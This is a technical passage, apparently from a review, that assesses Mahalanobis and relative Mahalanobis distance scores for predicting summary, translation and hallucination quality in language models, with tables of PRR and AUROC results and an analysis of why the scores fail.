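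A linear regression on perplexity and both RMD scores did slightly better for summaries, at 0.422. But Ren and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the data from all the datasets, so unlike the rank sum, it needs reference summaries for shifted inputs. A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary reached 0.381 on the pooled data and 0.337 on BBC articles. This check would have been the better choice for a service that receives only familiar articles.

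To measure the practical benefit, Ren and colleagues removed the outputs with the worst scores step by step and recorded the average quality of the rest. The table shows the area under the resulting curve. The areas are only useful for comparing scores within a column.

| Score | Summaries, human ratings | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.627 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.618 |
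| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.623 |
| Perplexity and output RMD | 0.478 | 0.646 |
| Perplexity and input RMD | 0.468 | 0.647 |

The rank sum discarded summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the news summaries until it had rejected about 30% of the total. A detector that removed both far shifts completely, using no information about individual summaries, would raise the average rating from 2.7 to 3.3. Both of the "All images are copyrighted" summaries were among the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries that the rank sum ranked worst.

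In translation, perplexity was the better single score until the system had rejected about 65% of the sentences. Few services could tolerate rejecting that many, so RMD is mainly useful for translation when combined with perplexity. The rank sum slightly outperformed COMET (area 0.644), a separate network trained on human ratings of translations.

These results depend on the mix of inputs. Half of the rated summaries came from far shifts, so much of the variation in RMD reflected differences between datasets. If 99% of a service's inputs were in-domain, nearly all of the RMD percentile range would reflect differences between in-domain inputs, and those differences have little to do with quality. Computing the percentiles from a fixed set of past outputs would at least keep an output's score from changing with the day's traffic.

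### Results on larger language models

Tests on large language models usually fit the task Gaussian to one dataset and then score new answers from the same dataset. This removes the differences between datasets, which RMD detects best. Such a test corresponds to the BBC column above, not the pooled column.

The usual measure in this work is the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). Like Ren and colleagues, researchers remove the answers with the worst scores first and compute the area A under the curve of average remaining quality. They then compare it with the areas for random removal and for an oracle that always removes the worst answer:

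PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

If random removal gives an area of 0.60, the oracle 0.90 and the score 0.66, the PRR is 0.2. A negative PRR means that removing answers by score leaves worse answers than removing them at random.

MD and RMD did poorly by this measure in Vashurin and colleagues' LM-Polygraph benchmark. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* reports that distance scores had previously done substantially worse than trivial baselines at selective generation. It repeats the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets for summarisation, question answering and mathematics. With an averaged embedding for each answer, MD and RMD mostly had PRRs near or below zero, whichever layer the embedding came from. They did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the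 probability of the answer was still a better predictor.

### One distance per token

The paper's own method measures a distance for every token of the answer before averaging. This retains information that an averaged embedding loses. Write hᵢ for the vector of token i, h̄ for the average of these vectors, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the Gaussian. Then

average of MD(hᵢ) = MD(h̄) + average of (hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − h̄)

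The last term measures how widely the tokens scatter around their own average. If Σ is the identity matrix, the term is 1 for the token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but 25 for (0, 5) and (0, −5), although both pairs average to (0, 0).

Fitting the Gaussian to tokens also provides far more data. A thousand answers of 50 tokens each give 50,000 vectors, enough to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, although tokens from the same answer are not independent.

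The full method has four steps:

1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts and keep the answers that pass a correctness test. For short answers this is an exact match with the reference, and for most longer ones it is a minimum score from AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another.
2. In every layer, fit a Gaussian to the token vectors of these correct answers. For the relative version, fit a second one to the tokens that the model generates for prompts from a general dataset.
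3. For a new answer, average the token distances in each layer.
4. Reduce the layer scores to ten numbers and use a linear regression, trained on answers of known quality, to predict the quality of the new answer.

Another version adds the probability of the whole answer to the regression. The paper reports 16 PRRs per model because it uses two quality measures for some datasets. The table shows their averages.

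| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability alone | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Regression on token MD | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Regression on token RMD | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Regression on token MD and answer probability | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Regression on token RMD and answer probability | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The best version improves on answer probability alone by 0.19 on Llama and 0.31 on Gemma. Plain MD accounts for most of that gain. The subtraction accounts for a little under a fifth of it on Llama and about a third on Gemma.

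The benefit is also uneven. When the regression includes answer probability, two thirds of the improvement from subtraction on Llama comes from one dataset of science questions (SciQ), where PRR rises from 0.178 to 0.542. By average rank across the 16 results, this version does slightly better on Llama with MD than with RMD, although the paper describes the improvement from RMD as consistent across all versions of the method. Without answer probability, subtraction lowers PRR on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) from 0.623 to 0.504 on Llama and from 0.657 to 0.537 on Gemma.

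Fitting the Gaussian only to correct answers in the first step raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The method therefore gets much of its information from labels, which ordinary RMD does not need. A few hundred labelled answers were usually enough. The method added 5% to 8% to the computation needed to generate an answer, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that sample several answers and compare them.

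The regression transfers poorly to new tasks. When trained only on other datasets, the version with RMD and answer probability had a PRR of 0.122 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.353 when trained on TruthfulQA itself and 0.277 for answer probability alone. A hybrid that combines the two scores outside the regression was more robust, with a PRR of 0.283. This test didn't include a corresponding MD version, so it is unclear whether the subtraction helps with transfer.

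### Four kinds of hallucination

The broadest test of RMD as a predictor of errors is *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, which compares 46 scores on hallucinations, meaning statements that lack support in the text or knowledge the model was supposed to use. It covers four tasks:

- RAGTruth contains summaries and answers based on a supplied text. Human annotators marked every passage that the text does not support, and one marked passage makes an answer wrong.
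- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia, without supplying the article.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and an answer is wrong if it contains too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. An answer is wrong if it accepts that the thing exists.

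The models are Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They are old because RAGTruth has human labels only for answers from the models used to build it. For each task and model, the task Gaussian uses 1,000 examples from the task's training split, and the reference Gaussian uses C4. The scores come from LM-Polygraph, which computes RMD as the difference between two square roots. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the three models.

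| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| MD in fewer dimensions | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity combined with MD | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Answer probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

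RMD was never better than chance here, and subtracting the reference score changed the AUROC of MD by at most 0.05. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. On RAGTruth, RMD had a PRR of −0.41, so a system that hid the answers with the highest RMD would show worse answers than one that hid answers at random. No score was reliable everywhere, but counting the tokens in an answer beat RMD on all four tasks.

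The paper suggests that distance scores measure how typical an answer is, and that a hallucinated answer can still be typical because it comes from the same model as the correct ones. That fits the near-zero correlation between RMD and quality among BBC summaries, where Ren and colleagues had ten times as many examples to fit each Gaussian. The explanation also suggests that distance could work where mistakes look unusual, which may be why RMD predicted wrong clicks well in the computer-use test described earlier.

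On RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, RMD's AUROC is around 0.3. It would be about 0.5 if right and wrong answers looked equally typical, so wrong answers look more typical than right ones. Reversing the sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7 on both tasks, close to the best scores in the study, but as with the hateful tweets, knowing when to reverse it requires labels. The explanations below of why the score systematically points the wrong way are inferences from the published figures.

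### A covariance matrix without enough data

With only 1,000 fitting examples, most directions of these models' embeddings have no estimated variance. The fitting examples all have almost the same distance, about 32, but tiny deviations in those directions can raise a new answer's distance into the hundreds.

The hybrid scores in the study provide a way to check whether this happened. The hybrid of perplexity and MD is the average of two percentiles:

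H = ½ (F_perplexity + F_MD)

Each F is the share of the fitting examples whose score is no higher than the new answer's. If every new answer is further away than every fitting example, F_MD is always 1. Two answers at the 30th and 70th percentiles for perplexity then get hybrid scores of 0.65 and 0.85. The distance does not affect their order, so the hybrid would have the same AUROC as perplexity.

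The hybrid matches perplexity to two decimal places on all four tasks. For Mistral and Llama 2 7B, the match also holds for each model separately, and the hybrid with RMD differs from perplexity by at most 0.01. RMD would behave the same way because the task's fitting examples are close to the task Gaussian but far from the reference Gaussian, so they score much lower than new answers. The pattern could also arise if the software computed embeddings differently for the fitting examples and the new answers. Either way, the hybrids in this study do not test whether distance can improve on perplexity, as it did for Ren and colleagues.

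The lack of data probably also makes MD and RMD noisier, but it does not explain why they rank answers backwards. Projecting the embeddings into fewer dimensions before estimating a covariance largely avoids the problem of missing variances, but this version of MD still scores only 0.32 on RAGTruth and 0.36 on NonExistentRefusal.

### Short answers and common mistakes

Answer length could explain the direction of the result on RAGTruth. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short answers tend to lie further from the mean. Suppose the token vectors in an answer are independent and have a variance of 1 along some axis. Their average then has a variance of 0.05 for 20-token answers and 0.005 for 200-token ones. A Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of both has a variance of 0.0275, so this axis adds an average of 1.8 to the squared distance for short answers and 0.18 for long ones.

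Long answers are also more often wrong on RAGTruth, partly because each extra sentence can add an unsupported statement. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contain a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. A score that falls with length would therefore rank wrong answers as more in-domain. The table compares RMD with one such score, the negative of the token count. The RMD values for Llama 2 13B are calculated from the three-model averages.

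| Model | RAGTruth, reversed length | RAGTruth, RMD | NonExistentRefusal, reversed length | NonExistentRefusal, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On RAGTruth the two scores are close and rank the models in the same order, as expected if RMD mostly reflected length. One could test this directly by computing the AUROC of RMD separately among answers of similar length. If length is the cause, the AUROC should rise to about 0.5.

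The explanation fails on NonExistentRefusal. Length is by far the most informative for Llama 2 13B, but RMD is at chance for that model and far below chance for the other two.

The frequency of mistakes fits those results better. Llama 2 7B accepted the invented thing as real in 96% of its answers, Mistral in 94% and Llama 2 13B in 83%. If the answers used for fitting contained mistakes at similar rates, the task Gaussian was fitted mostly to wrong answers, so the rare correct refusals looked unusual. The two models with the most mistakes also have the lowest AUROCs. Mistakes are nearly as common on PreciseWikiQA, but RMD is close to chance there, perhaps because a wrong name or date looks much like a right one.

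Fitting the task Gaussian only to correct answers, as the token-level method does, should reduce this problem. But Llama 2 7B would correctly refuse only about 40 of 1,000 questions about invented things, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 4,096 dimensions.
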